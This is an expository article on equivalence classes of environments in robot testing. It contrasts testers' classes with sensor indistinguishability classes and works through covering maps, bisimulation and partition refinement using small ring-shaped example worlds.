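# Equivalence classes of environments in robot testing

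## Robots, worlds and tests

In robot testing, an equivalence class of environments is a set of environments treated as interchangeable. Roboticists who study sensing put two environments in one class when a robot would get the same sensor readings in both, however it moved. Testers use the term differently, grouping two environments when they are willing to run the robot in only one of them. Both groups need such classes because a delivery robot or a driverless car will meet far more situations than anyone can try out beforehand, so any judgement of the machine has to rest on a few of them.

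### States, commands and readings

A robot consists of sensors, motors and a computer that connects the two. Take a robot vacuum cleaner with a bump sensor, a switch behind the front plate that closes a circuit when the plate presses against a wall. The *state*, x, is a full description of the robot and its surroundings at one moment: where the cleaner stands, which way it faces, where the walls are. A *command*, u, such as "forward ten centimetres", changes the state, and the transition function f gives the result:

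x' = f(x, u)

Here x' is the next state. If the cleaner faces a wall ten centimetres away, the command moves it up against the wall, and repeating the command leaves it there. The *sensor mapping*, h, gives the reading y = h(x) for each state x. For the bump sensor, h(x) is 1 when the plate touches a wall and 0 otherwise. *Virtual Reality for Robots* (Suomalainen, Nilles and LaValle, 2019) sets out this same model and ends with a demonstration on a commercial vacuum cleaner.

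LaValle (2020), in *12.3.1 Grid Problems*, a section of the textbook *Planning Algorithms*, counts the walls as part of the state because a robot without a map lacks information about them just as it lacks information about its position. The state is then a triple (p, d, e) of position, direction and environment. The environment never changes during a run, but the robot's information about it does. LaValle (2009), in *Filtering and Planning in Information Spaces*, gives the example of a range finder that reports a wall three metres ahead. A robot with a map can use the reading to narrow down where it is, while one that knows its position but has no map can use it to narrow down where the walls are. A robot with neither can only rule out some combinations of position and environment.

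A *world* consists of the possible states, the state in which the robot starts, the effect of its commands and its sensor readings. *Equivalent Environments and Covering Spaces for Robots* (Weinstein and LaValle, 2024) uses the same definition but calls a world an "environment" and writes it (X, x₀, h, p). Here p is the continuous-time counterpart of f. It gives the state that the robot reaches after a *control signal*, which is a sequence of commands over time. Because a world includes its start state x₀, entering the same building by a different door gives a different world. Comparing two worlds makes sense only for the same robot, with the same commands and the same range of possible readings in both.

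### What a reading leaves open

The bump sensor has two readings and the cleaner has an enormous number of states, so most of the state stays hidden. The *preimage* of a reading y is the set of all states that produce it:

h⁻¹(y) = {x : h(x) = y}

For the bump sensor, the preimage of 1 contains every state in which the plate touches a wall, in any room and at any angle, and the preimage of 0 contains all other states. Each state has exactly one reading, so it lies in exactly one preimage. A division with no gaps or overlaps is called a *partition*.

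An *equivalence relation* is another way to describe a partition. It links every item to itself, it holds in both directions, and if a is equivalent to b and b to c, then a is equivalent to c. "Gives the same reading as" meets all three conditions, and the sets of mutually equivalent states are the preimages. "Looks nearly the same as" fails the third, because small differences add up between a and c. Noise can also make preimages overlap, so that they no longer form a partition. LaValle (2020), in *11.1.1 Sensors*, describes a sensor that should report whether a whole number is negative, zero or positive, but may be off by one before it takes the sign. Zero can then produce any of the three readings, so it belongs to all three preimages.

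Yet most of a robot's uncertainty has nothing to do with noise. Even a perfect sensor can be very coarse. LaValle gives the example of a pad at the entrance to a parking garage, which detects a car quite reliably but does not indicate what kind of car it was, exactly where it drove or how fast.

A second sensor can divide the sets further. Suppose the cleaner also has a proximity sensor that reports whether a wall lies within five centimetres. The two sensors have four possible pairs of readings, but a robot cannot touch a wall that is more than five centimetres away, so only three sets remain: touching, near without touching, and far. A compass that reports one of eight directions increases the three sets to 24. Each of these is the intersection of one preimage from every sensor, and together they form the *common refinement* of the sensors' partitions, which is the coarsest partition that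 keeps every distinction any sensor makes. A second bump switch behind the same plate would not create more sets, because it divides the states exactly as the first one does.

Movement can also distinguish states that a single sensor reading cannot. The cleaner's bump sensor reads 0 whether the cleaner is ten centimetres or a metre from a wall. After one forward command, it reads 1 in the near case and still 0 in the far one. By counting its steps until the first bump, a robot can measure its distance from the wall with only this binary sensor.

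The robot can use its whole *history*, the record of commands sent and readings received so far. LaValle (2020), in *History*, writes the history at stage k as the readings y₁, …, yₖ together with the commands u₁, …, uₖ₋₁. There is one more reading than there are commands because the robot takes a reading before its first move, and every step after that adds one of each. The *controller* is the software that turns a history into the next command. Some controllers use only the last reading, while others build an elaborate map, but the software computes that map from the history and whatever the designers put in at the start. No controller can take the state itself as input, since nothing on board has access to it.

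### Seven small worlds

We can work all this out by hand for a much simpler robot. It stands on one cell of a ring and has two commands, which move it one step clockwise or counterclockwise. Its only sensor reports whether the current cell has a door (D) or no door (N), and the robot always starts on a door cell. It has a memory, so it can count its steps, but it cannot mark the floor, and every door gives the same reading.

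There are seven worlds in which this robot might find itself.

| World | Shape | Readings, clockwise from the start |
|---|---|---|
| A2 | ring of 2 cells | D N |
| A4 | ring of 4 cells | D N D N |
| A6 | ring of 6 cells | D N D N D N |
| A∞ | endless corridor | D N D N D N …, and the same pattern in the other direction |
| B3 | ring of 3 cells | D N N |
| B6 | ring of 6 cells | D N N D N N |
| C5 | ring of 5 cells | D N D N N |

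In the corridor, "clockwise" and "counterclockwise" name the two directions. The rings and the corridor resemble an example in Weinstein and LaValle, who compare a robot on a circle with a robot on an endless line. Here, the robot moves in discrete steps.

Cell numbers increase clockwise from 0, the starting cell. On a ring of n cells, a clockwise step adds one to the cell number, except from cell n − 1, where it leads back to 0. In the corridor, the numbers continue without end in both directions. The doors, which determine the sensor mapping, are on the even cells in the A worlds, on the multiples of three in the B worlds, and on cells 0 and 2 in C5. If the robot in C5 takes two steps clockwise and one back, its history is D, clockwise, N, clockwise, D, counterclockwise, N.

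The six rings have 26 cells in total, 11 with a door and 15 without. A single reading of D therefore leaves 11 candidates on the rings, plus every second cell of the corridor. There are fewer candidates at the start of a run because the robot begins on cell 0, but that cell has a door in all seven worlds, so the first reading doesn't rule out any world.

### Test cases, representatives and coverage

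A *test case* is a planned run with a stated standard of success. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 247 papers on robot testing, divides a test case into a precondition, an input, an expected outcome and a postcondition. Its example is a restaurant robot that has to reach Table 3. The precondition is that the robot is on, stands in the kitchen and has a map of the restaurant. The input is the table's position. The expected outcome is that the robot plans a collision-free route, avoids whatever gets in its way and never exceeds 0.8 metres per second. The postcondition is that it stands within 0.3 metres of the table and has signalled that the task is complete.

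A person or program then compares what happened with what should have happened and gives a *verdict* of pass or fail. The verdict is based on events in the world, so a robot that runs into a guest and then signals a successful delivery has failed, whatever its own sensors recorded.

In the model, a precondition picks out a world and a test tries out a controller in it. There are too many worlds to test each one. In LaValle's grid problems, an environment is defined by which tiles are free and which are blocked. A floor of 100 tiles allows 2¹⁰⁰ environments, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and testing them all at one per second would take about 4 × 10²² years. Real rooms allow even more, since a chair can stand anywhere, not just on a tile. Only a limited number of tests can be run, and tests on real hardware are slow and expensive.

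Testers therefore want to sort the endless possible worlds into a modest number of classes, so that the verdict for one member of a class holds for all the others. A short list of tests would then be enough. Software testers have long used a similar technique, *equivalence partitioning*, on the inputs of ordinary programs. According to Chur and colleagues, a class is a set of inputs or outputs that the system treats the same, and testers assume that a test of one member is representative of the whole class. The world that testers pick to stand for its class is the *representative*.

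*Coverage* is the share of listed classes from which testers have tried at least one world. If the list has ten classes and the tests come from eight of them, coverage is 80 per cent, and forty more tests from the same eight do not change it. The figure therefore depends on which classes are listed. Chur and colleagues warn that coverage indicates how complete a set of tests is but does not guarantee that the tests will find the defects.

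### Two meanings of "class"

Much confusion about coverage comes from two meanings of the word "class". A *tester's class* is a set of worlds that testers treat as interchangeable, such as "wet road at night". An *indistinguishability class* is a set of worlds that return the same readings for every possible control signal, so the robot cannot tell them apart. The survey by Chur and colleagues confuses the two. Its entry on equivalence partitioning defines the testers' technique but gives the classes of Weinstein and LaValle as the example from robotics, although Weinstein and LaValle do not discuss testing. Their classes are defined by the worlds, the sensors and the commands, without any assumption about what one world in a class shows about the rest. A tester's class changes when testers change their minds about which worlds are interchangeable. New software does not change an indistinguishability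 class, but a new sensor may split it.

Testers group worlds into classes, and so do the limits of a robot's sensors, which leave some worlds impossible for it to tell apart. Neither kind of class need fit inside the other. Two wet roads at night send very different images to a car's camera, so one tester's class can contain many worlds that the car can tell apart. A tester can also separate worlds that the robot cannot tell apart. In LaValle's grid problems, two of the environments differ only in a free tile that the robot cannot reach, and the robot's one sensor reports whether its last command moved it. No sequence of commands can reveal whether the tile exists. A tester with the floor plans might list "building with a sealed room" and "building without one" as separate classes and test both. The robot would receive the same readings in both runs, so a controller with no random element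 would send the same commands.

The seven small worlds show how the mix-up can mislead a tester. Suppose a tester sorts them by shape, into rings and corridors. The controller under test takes two steps clockwise and stops, and it passes if it ends on a door cell. The tester picks A4 to represent the rings and A∞ to represent the corridors, simulating A∞ by adding new cells as the robot advances. Both runs pass, and coverage is 100 per cent. But the controller fails in B3 and B6, which are also rings, because two steps lead to a cell without a door. The coverage figure is correct for the tester's classes, but it does not mean that the robot has been through every situation it can tell apart.

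To compute coverage for the robot's own classes, we need to know which of the seven worlds it can tell apart if it can walk for any length of time and turn round at any point. The worlds differ in the number of cells, the spacing of the doors and whether the path ever leads back to the start, and it isn't obvious which of these differences a door sensor can detect.

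## When two worlds are the same to a robot

A door sensor can detect how the doors are spaced, but not how many cells a ring has or whether the path leads back to the start. The seven small worlds therefore fall into three indistinguishability classes: {A2, A4, A6, A∞}, {B3, B6} and {C5}. Weinstein and LaValle provide the definition used here and several ways to prove that two worlds belong to the same class. Their February 2024 preprint became a chapter of *Topology and AI*, edited by Farber and González (2024).

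### Equal readings for every control signal

Take two worlds, E = (X, x₀, h, p) and E′ = (X′, x₀′, h′, p′), and write ū for a control signal. The signal takes the robot to the state p(ū) in E and to the state p′(ū) in E′. The sensor then gives the reading h(p(ū)) in one world and h′(p′(ū)) in the other. The worlds are indistinguishable if these readings agree whatever the signal:

h(p(ū)) = h′(p′(ū)) for every ū

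The short form is h∘p = h′∘p′, where h∘p means "first apply p, then h".

The equation compares only the readings at the end of a run, but it implies that the readings along the way agree too. The first three seconds of a ten-second control signal are themselves a control signal, so the readings must agree at the three-second mark, and likewise at every other moment. Endless runs need no separate condition, because any disagreement would appear after some finite time. The states need not agree, however. After ten clockwise steps, the robot is on cell 4 in A6 and on cell 10 in A∞, and both cells have a door.

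In the seven worlds, only the net number of clockwise steps matters. Call it k, and count counterclockwise steps as negative. In all four A worlds the robot reads D exactly when k is even, because going round a ring of two, four or six cells never turns an even number into an odd one. In B3 and B6 it reads D when k is a multiple of three. In C5 it reads D when k leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 on division by five. Two short walks from the start are enough to separate the classes:

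| Class | After two steps clockwise | After two steps counterclockwise |
|---|---|---|
| A2, A4, A6, A∞ | D | D |
| B3, B6 | N | N |
| C5 | D | N |

The tester ran the robot in A4 and A∞ and reported full coverage of rings and corridors. But the robot cannot distinguish A4 from A∞, so the two runs covered the same equivalence class, which is only one class in three.

The equation also requires both worlds to have the same commands and the same possible readings. If the robot could jump in E′ but not in E, the left-hand side would have no value for a signal that included a jump. The equation also compares two readings, which makes no sense when one is a door signal and the other a temperature. Weinstein and LaValle call the commands and readings the interfaces between the robot and its environment, and their analysis does not cover robots with different actuators or sensors.

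Weinstein (2025), in *G-systems and 4E Cognitive Science*, regards it as a weakness of the whole model that the set of states depends on the robot's body. For a rod-shaped robot, a state is a placement of the rod in the available space. If an engineer attaches a second rod with a movable joint, the robot gains a command for the joint, and the states and the sensor mapping change too. The model does not relate the new states to the old ones. A list of equivalence classes therefore applies only to one robot as built, and testers cannot simply reuse it after modifying the robot.

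### Matching one world to another

Nobody can try every control signal, so a proof that two worlds are indistinguishable needs some object that vouches for all signals at once. The simplest is a *homomorphism*, a map q that sends each state of E′ to a state of E and meets three conditions:

- q(x₀′) = x₀, so the start goes to the start.
- q(p′(ū)) = p(ū) for every ū, so the robot's movements in the two worlds stay matched.
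- h′(x′) = h(q(x′)) for every state x′ of E′, so matched states have equal readings.

If such a map exists, the worlds are indistinguishable, and the proof takes one line:

h(p(ū)) = h(q(p′(ū))) = h′(p′(ū))

The left-hand equality replaces p(ū) by q(p′(ū)), which is allowed because the movements match. The right-hand one holds because matched states have equal readings.

The map from A6 to A2 sends each cell number to its remainder when divided by two. Cells 0, 2 and 4, which have doors, go to cell 0, and the other three go to cell 1. A clockwise step from cell 5 of A6 leads to cell 0, and so does a clockwise step from cell 1 of A2, so the map still holds where the ring closes. The map from B6 to B3 works the same way, using remainders when divided by three.

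Indistinguishable worlds don't always have a homomorphism between them, however. A4 and A6 have none in either direction. A map from A6 to A4 would have to send cell 0 to cell 0 and match the robot's position after every step. After six clockwise steps, the robot is back on cell 0 in A6 but on cell 2 in A4, so the map would have to send cell 0 to two places. A map from A4 to A6 has the same conflict after four steps. The two rings are still indistinguishable because each has a homomorphism to A2 and indistinguishability is transitive.

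### Covering maps

A∞ has a homomorphism to every ring in its class, and each of these maps wraps the corridor round the ring. Topologists, who study the features of a shape that survive stretching and bending, call such a wrapping a *covering map*. Formally, a continuous map q from X′ onto X is a covering map if every point of X has a neighbourhood N such that the part of X′ that q sends into N consists of separate open pieces, and q matches each piece with the whole of N, one to one and continuously in both directions. X′ is then a *covering space* of X. *The Fundamental Group*, a textbook chapter, pictures a line covering a circle as a helix that stands above the circle and projects down onto it. Above any short arc of the circle, each turn of the helix contains one copy of that arc.

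Weinstein and LaValle's preprint has a looser definition, which requires only that q reach all of X and look like an exact copy near each point of X′. That isn't quite enough. A piece of the helix two turns long, without its endpoints, meets this definition because it lies over the whole circle and looks like the circle near each of its points. But a robot on the circle can walk three laps in one direction, while a robot on the piece runs out of line before it finishes two. The standard definition excludes the piece because, over the spot where it ends, not all of the copies are complete.

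Their main example is a robot that moves round a circle of radius 1 at unit speed, with the commands +1 for counterclockwise and −1 for clockwise. After a signal of duration T, its angle in radians is

θ(ū) = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt

which is simply the time spent going counterclockwise minus the time spent going clockwise. Now put the robot on an endless line, where the same integral gives its position. The covering map q sends position t on the line to the point at angle t on the circle, so positions 0, 2π, 4π and so on all go to the starting point. Whatever the sensor mapping h on the circle may be, define the one on the line by h′(t) = h(q(t)). If the robot drives forward for 2π seconds, about 6.28, it has come home on the circle and is 6.28 units from home on the line, and it gets the same reading. The map q is a homomorphism, so this holds for every other signal too. Nothing in the argument depends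 on which h we started with. However good the sensor, a robot on a circle can't rule out that it is on a line.

The *lifting theorem* extends this to other shapes. Let E be a world with state space X, and let X′ be a covering space of X with a starting point that lies over x₀. Suppose that each state of E can be reached by some control signal, and that the space of control signals is path-connected (any signal can change gradually into any other) and locally path-connected (nearby signals can do so without a detour through distant ones). Then X′ has a sensor mapping h′ and a movement rule p′ that make it a world indistinguishable from E.

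The proof builds both p′ and h′. As the robot moves through X, its trajectory passes from one small neighbourhood to the next, and above each neighbourhood exactly one piece of X′ continues the trajectory built so far. Following these pieces gives the trajectory in X′, called the *lift*. *Lifting Properties*, an online text on algebraic topology, includes the result that two lifts of the same map on a connected space agree everywhere if they agree at one point, so the choice of starting point fixes the whole of p′. The sensor mapping is h′ = h∘q, which gives each point of X′ the same reading as the point of X below it.

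The conditions on the control signals are there to make p′ continuous. Lifting can fail if the space of signals has a hole that a loop of signals could go around. Weinstein and LaValle rule this out by shortening every signal from its end until only the empty signal remains, which shrinks the entire space to a point. Local path-connectedness also matters because, as *Lifting Properties* notes, the general criterion for lifting can fail without it. Both kinds of connectedness hold for the *measurable* control signals, a very broad set that includes signals with sudden switches between commands. Weinstein and LaValle change one such signal into another by replacing more and more of it, from the start, with the other signal while adjusting the duration. Their corollary for these signals omits the condition that the robot can reach every state. They leave open how far the conditions can be weakened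 in general.

The seven small worlds don't need this topology, since the robot there moves in steps and the remainder maps are already homomorphisms. But the topology does explain why the robot can't tell A4 from A6. Two worlds are indistinguishable if both cover a third world, or if a third covers both, provided that the movements and readings match under the covering maps. A4 and A6 meet this condition in both ways, since both cover A2 and A∞ covers both.

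### False loop closure

Covering maps matter to roboticists because of a familiar problem in map-building. A robot that draws a map while working out its own position on it performs *simultaneous localization and mapping*, or SLAM. Small errors in measured movement add up, so a place the robot returns to appears at a second point on the map. The software has to recognise the place, a step called *loop closure*, then merge the two points and adjust the distances on the map to fit.

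A *false* loop closure merges two places that are different. A covering map does the same. The one from A∞ to A6, for example, merges cells 0, 6, 12 and so on into a single cell. If the robot is in A∞ and its software draws a ring of six cells, the robot's map is wrong about the building but predicts every reading correctly, so no further walking will expose the mistake. A robot in A6 can make the opposite error, adding new doors to an ever longer corridor, and its readings will never contradict that map either. Most false closures can be detected, because one or a few matching readings mislead the software only until the robot walks on and finds a difference. Weinstein and LaValle treat complete indistinguishability as the extreme case, in which there is no difference to find.

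One solution is to assume that the robot can recognise some places as unique. *Map Learning with Indistinguishable Locations* (2013) describes a robot that explores a building with sonar and recognises hallway junctions only by type. It can also tell whether a junction is the only one of its type, which the paper calls a "rather strong assumption". In A2, which has a single door, a robot with this ability would know after two steps that it was back at the start. The door sensor alone would not give it this information, because the reading D does not show whether there are other doors.

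Liberzon and Mitra (2025), in *Indistinguishability in Localization and Control with Coarse Information*, show that indistinguishability limits what mapping software can rule out. They call a SLAM algorithm *sound* if the set of possible states it computes always includes the true one. If the robot's initial information allows two indistinguishable starting states, a sound algorithm can never discard the false one. An algorithm that did would also discard that state in a run where it was the true one, because it relies only on the readings, which are the same in both runs. It would therefore be unsound.

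Their example is a robot on a line at position x, with one landmark at an unknown position m. The sensor reports 1 if the landmark is within distance r and 0 otherwise. If we shift the robot and the landmark by the same amount, the distance between them and every later reading stay the same, so a robot at 3 metres with a landmark at 5 is indistinguishable from a robot at 10 metres with a landmark at 12. If the offset x − m differs by an amount s between two cases, a single command can put the robot exactly r from the landmark in one case and r + s from it in the other, which gives the readings 1 and 0. The classes are therefore exactly the sets of states with equal offsets. The robot can move back and forth to work out where the landmark is relative to itself, but not where either of them is on the line.

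### Bisimulation

Some indistinguishable worlds have no covering space in common. Weinstein and LaValle compare a circle with the side of a cylinder. The robot's position on the circle is an angle, and on the cylinder it also has a height between 0 and 1. In both worlds, the sensor reports only the sine of the angle. If the commands change the angle in the same way in both worlds, the readings always agree. The map that drops the height is a homomorphism, but it isn't a covering map, because it sends a whole vertical segment to one point. No third space can cover both worlds either, because near each of its points it would have to look like both a piece of a line and a piece of a surface. The same example works if the height is replaced by any other quantity that affects neither the readings nor what later commands do to them.

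So a homomorphism or covering map between two worlds proves that they are indistinguishable, but two worlds can be indistinguishable without one. They are indistinguishable exactly when there is a *bisimulation* between them. A bisimulation is a set R of pairs (x, x′), with x a state of E and x′ a state of E′, that includes the pair of start states. The two states in each pair have equal readings, and if the robot carries out the same control signal from both, the resulting states are also a pair in R. Unlike a homomorphism, R can pair a state of either world with several states of the other.

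Two worlds are indistinguishable if and only if there is a bisimulation between them. Given two indistinguishable worlds, let R be the set of all pairs of states that the robot reaches from the two starts by the same signal. R contains the pair of start states, which the empty signal gives, and the readings in every pair agree because the worlds are indistinguishable. If the robot reaches a pair by ū and then carries out v̄, it reaches the new pair by ū followed by v̄, so that pair is also in R. Hence R is a bisimulation. Conversely, any bisimulation contains the start pair and therefore every pair the robot can reach from it by equal signals. The readings in all these pairs agree, so the worlds are indistinguishable.

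The theorem requires that commands have a defined effect from every state, not just along runs from the start, and that any two control signals joined end to end form another control signal. Measurable signals meet the second condition, but signals that must vary continuously do not, because one may end at full speed and the next begin at rest.

For A4 and A6, R consists of the pairs in which both cell numbers are even or both are odd. That is 12 of the 24 possible pairs, and the robot reaches all 12 by walking clockwise. For A4 and B3, the attempt fails after two steps because any bisimulation would have to pair cell 2 of A4 with cell 2 of B3, and only one of them has a door.

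Computer scientists usually use "bisimilar" in a weaker sense. As Liberzon and Mitra point out, the usual definition allows a step from one state to be matched by a step from the other under a different command, as long as the readings stay equal. C5 and its mirror image, which has doors on cells 0 and 3, would be bisimilar in this sense, since a clockwise step in one corresponds to a counterclockwise step in the other. Our robot can tell them apart by taking two steps clockwise, which brings it to a door only in C5.

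A robot's memory can also be bisimilar to its world. *An Internal Model Principle For Robots* (Weinstein, Alshammari and colleagues, 2024) pairs the states of a world with the robot's internal states, under the same conditions. For example, a memory with two states, "even" and "odd", that switches at every step is bisimilar to A6, the ring of six cells. This memory predicts every reading in A2, A4, A6 and A∞, so perfect prediction doesn't show that a robot has the right map.

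### Sensors that report only local shape

In the lifting theorem, the covering world's sensor readings are copied from the world it covers. A sensor that responds only to the shape of its immediate surroundings gives matching readings without this step, because a covering space has the same shape near each point as the space it covers. Weinstein and LaValle prove a version of this for *metric* covering maps, which also preserve distances within a small area.

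Their condition on the spaces needs a correction, though. It requires small neighbourhoods of different radii around the same point to be isometric, meaning that all distances in one match those in the other. A disc one metre across and a disc half a metre across can't be isometric. For ordinary rooms, the condition should require the neighbourhoods to have the same shape, whatever their size, and the sensor to ignore size. With that change, the argument holds.

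The wall-following robot in the preprint has such a sensor. It moves in a room with straight walls and detects whether it is touching a wall, whether it is at a corner and, if so, whether the corner is convex or points into the room. Suppose the room is square and has a square pillar in the middle. One lap along the outer wall takes the robot past four convex corners. Now imagine a covering space in which the robot has to go round twice, past eight corners, to get back to its starting point. It gets the same readings in the same order, with the same lengths of wall in between. Two laps turn the robot through 720 degrees, so the covering space wouldn't fit on one flat floor, but it would resemble two storeys of a parking garage connected by ramps.

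The *gap sensor* has a longer range. It reports the directions in which the distance to the nearest wall jumps, as at the edge of a doorway, but not the distances themselves. A robot can use the order of these gaps to build a tree-shaped map good enough for finding shortest routes, provided the region has no obstacles to go around. If it has one, the robot may circle it and keep adding the same areas to its map as new ones. Because the sensor responds to everything in view, a covering space gives matching readings only if it preserves the pattern of gaps visible from each point. Weinstein and LaValle draw two covering spaces of the same region. One preserves the patterns, so a robot with a gap sensor cannot tell it from the original. The other contains a spot from which four gaps are visible, which happens nowhere in the original, so a robot that reaches that spot can tell the two apart.

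The third case is a network of passages whose junctions have no labels. The robot detects only how many passages meet at each junction. A network shaped like the edges of a tetrahedron has four junctions and one shaped like the edges of a cube has eight, but three passages meet at every junction in both. If all the passages are equally long, the robot can't tell the two networks apart. Both unroll into the same endless tree, which topologists call their *universal covering space*. According to Weinstein and LaValle, a robot with this sensor can distinguish two networks if and only if they unroll into different trees.

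This also lets them use a robot to prove a fact of pure topology, that no single space covers both of two networks. In one network, the robot can circle a loop forever and meet only four-way junctions. In the other, every route without U-turns eventually reaches a three-way junction. A robot could therefore tell the networks apart, which would be impossible if one space covered both.

### One-way indistinguishability

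Weinstein and LaValle also compare places before anyone has decided what the robot will sense there. A place X is *strongly indistinguishable* from a place X′ if, for every choice of sensor mapping and movement rule on X, some choice on X′ makes the two worlds indistinguishable. The lifting theorem implies that a place is strongly indistinguishable from each of its covering spaces, provided that the space of control signals meets the theorem's conditions.

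The relation works in one direction only. If each command is still a single step, a ring of six cells can reproduce all 2³ = 8 door patterns of a ring of three by repeating them. But 56 of the larger ring's 2⁶ = 64 patterns don't repeat after three cells, so the smaller ring can't reproduce them. A robot that finds one door in every six cells can conclude that its ring has at least six cells, but not that it has at most six, because a ring of twelve with two doors six cells apart gives the same readings. Unless the robot can leave a marker, its readings can set a lower limit on the size of a loop but no upper limit.

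Strong indistinguishability orders environments, and Weinstein and LaValle describe the higher ones as more ambiguous. At the top are universal covering spaces, which have no loops left to unroll. With suitable sensor readings, each can look the same to a robot as any environment it covers.

### Robots that discard data

Most robots don't keep everything their sensors deliver. A *filter*, in Weinstein and LaValle's sense, is an equivalence relation that specifies which readings or whole histories count as the same. Two worlds are equivalent under a filter if, for every control signal, the filter equates the histories produced in the two worlds. If the filter merges nothing, this is ordinary indistinguishability. Any other filter either makes the classes of worlds larger or leaves them unchanged.

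Suppose the door sensor could detect colour, and the doors in A4 were red on cell 0 and blue on cell 2, while the one door in A2 was red. The robot could then tell the rings apart after two steps. If its software reduced both colours to "door" before storing the reading, the two worlds would be equivalent again. Filters can also describe a robot that remembers the order of events but not the time between them, or one that turns a second of pushing against a wall into a single label such as "hard".

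The classes under a filter depend on the software, so an update can change them. A tester who derives the classes from the sensor's data sheet may count two worlds as different even though the program discards the difference. Classes derived from the stored data may group two worlds that a later version of the program can distinguish.

### Whether real places repeat

The lifting theorem applies to actual robots even though real places never repeat exactly. Two hotel corridors with the same doors will differ in their scuff marks and in the light from their windows, and a good enough camera could tell them apart. But the theorem doesn't need two real places to match, because the readings in its covering world are copies of those in the original. If the camera on the circle can see a scuff mark, the same mark appears on every turn of the line. The robot can't rule out such a world because it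 fits all the readings.

A robot that passes the same scuff marks in the same order every 40 metres could be going round a loop or along an endless corridor with repeating marks. It has very good reason to infer that it is in a loop, since nobody builds such a corridor. But that inference uses knowledge about buildings as well as the robot's readings. Designers have to put that knowledge into the software, and it can be wrong in a building that does repeat.

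How much of a building has to repeat to mislead a robot depends on the sensor. Evenly spaced doors are enough to mislead the door sensor, and matching corners and walls are enough to mislead the wall-following robot. Liberzon and Mitra mention symmetric hallways, where two locations produce similar measurements, as a well-known difficulty for SLAM. Misleading a camera would take a copy of every visible detail, so an exact match is much less likely to occur by chance with rich sensors.

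In the mathematics, h′ can be any copy of the readings, but a real sensor responds in a fixed way. Weinstein points out that a camera reacts to light in the same way wherever it is, yet the model gives no way to work out its sensor mapping in a new environment from its mapping in the old one. So the theorem may supply readings that no arrangement of walls and paint would produce in the robot's actual sensor. For example, some sensor mapping makes the covering space with four visible gaps indistinguishable from the original region, but the gap sensor does not. Before testers treat a covering space as a world that their robot could mistake for another, they need to check that the robot's own sensor would give the copied readings there.

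## Computing the classes, and how a new sensor or marker splits them

In finite worlds, nobody has to guess a covering map or a bisimulation, because a short algorithm called *partition refinement* finds the indistinguishability classes. According to Rahmani and O'Kane, in *Equivalence notions for state space minimization of combinatorial filters*, it is also the usual way to compute the coarsest bisimulation of a system, which merges as many states as possible. The algorithm starts by treating all states with equal readings as the same and separates them only when a command exposes a difference:

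1. List the states of all the worlds together and group them by reading.
2. Apply every command to every state. If two members of a group move to different groups under the same command, separate them.
3. Repeat step 2 with the new groups until a full round changes nothing.

After k rounds, two states share a group exactly when no sequence of up to k commands gives them different readings. Once the splitting stops, any command takes two states in the same group to states that also share a group. Sharing a group is then a bisimulation, so two worlds are indistinguishable if and only if their start states are in the same group.

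The six rings among our seven small worlds have 26 cells in total. The seventh world, the corridor A∞, has infinitely many, but we can use A2 in its place because the map that wraps the corridor around A2 is a homomorphism.

| Round | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 11 cells with a door, 15 without |
| 1 | 4 | The cells without a door split by where the neighbouring doors are: on both sides (7), only counterclockwise (4) or only clockwise (4) |
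| 2 | 7 | The door cells split into those of the A rings (6), those of the B rings (3), cell 0 of C5 and cell 2 of C5 |
| 3 | 10 | Cells 1, 3 and 4 of C5 separate from the cells of the other rings |
| 4 | 10 | Nothing splits |

All the start cells have doors, so they share a group in round 0. They still share one after round 1, because every door in these worlds has a doorless cell on each side. Round 2 splits them into the three classes. Of the ten final groups, two come from the A rings, three from the B rings and five from C5. If we treat each group as a single cell and keep the commands, we get A2, B3 and C5, the smallest world in each class.

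The number of rounds determines how long a run must be to separate two given worlds, but different pairs may need different runs. Earlier, we used a two-step walk in each direction to separate the three classes. One run of four clockwise steps also separates them, with readings D N D N D in the A worlds, D N N D N in the B worlds and D N D N N in C5. No run of three steps separates all three classes.

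The order in which we split the groups doesn't affect the outcome. In *The Limits of Learning and Planning*, Sakcak, Weinstein and LaValle call a grouping *sufficient* if the current group and the command determine the next group. A deterministic system has only one coarsest sufficient grouping that keeps the original groups apart.

In an infinite world, the splitting may never stop. In an endless corridor with a single door, for example, every cell within k steps of the door has its own group after k rounds, while all the cells farther away still share one, so the next round always splits that shared group.

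### How long a run has to be

Suppose two worlds have n and m states. If all of these states give the same reading, no run can tell the worlds apart. Otherwise the algorithm starts with at least two groups, and each round that splits a group adds at least one more. There can't be more groups than states, so at most n + m − 2 rounds split a group. Each round corresponds to one more move, so if any run can tell the worlds apart, some run of at most n + m − 2 moves can.

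For A4 and C5 the limit is seven moves, although two are enough. Other pairs need the full number. If the robot can only walk clockwise, it reads D N D N in A2 and D N D D in a ring of three cells whose readings are D N D. The first difference comes after three moves, which is the limit of 2 + 3 − 2.

Edward Moore's 1956 paper *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* contains the same bound, but in symbols instead of moves. The reading before the first move counts as a symbol, so for two machines with n states each, Moore's bound of 2n − 1 symbols is the same as our bound of 2n − 2 moves. The bound does change when readings belong to moves instead of states, as in LaValle's grid problems, where the sensor reports whether the last command moved the robot. That robot has no reading before it moves, so all the states start in one group and the bound rises by one move, to n + m − 1.

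The bound guarantees that a distinguishing run exists, but a robot that doesn't know which worlds it has to separate may need to try many runs. With two commands, there are 1,024 runs of ten moves. On a ring, the robot can avoid this search by walking clockwise, which takes it past every cell. If it knows that its ring has at most six cells, ten clockwise steps are always enough to find its class.

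Without a limit on the number of states, no finite run can show that two environments are equivalent. A ring of 2,002 cells with doors on all the even cells except cell 1,000 gives the same readings as A4 for 999 steps in either direction. A longer run would distinguish this ring from A4, but a larger ring with its missing door farther away would still match A4 throughout that run.

According to Schapire (1988), *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata*, Gold proved that an experimenter who can reset an unknown finite machine and knows how many states it has can identify it in finite time. Gold also proved that an experimenter who doesn't know the number of states can still identify the machine "in the limit", which means that the guesses eventually become correct and stay correct, but the experimenter can't tell when this has happened.

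Other knowledge can sometimes replace the limit. Sakcak and colleagues describe a robot at one end of an L-shaped corridor whose two arms have unknown lengths. Its sensor reports only whether something blocked its last move. The robot walks along one arm until it is blocked, turns the corner and walks until it is blocked again. The two step counts determine the lengths of the arms and the robot's position. Their example sets a maximum length for the arms, but this procedure doesn't use it, because the robot only has to know that the corridor is L-shaped.

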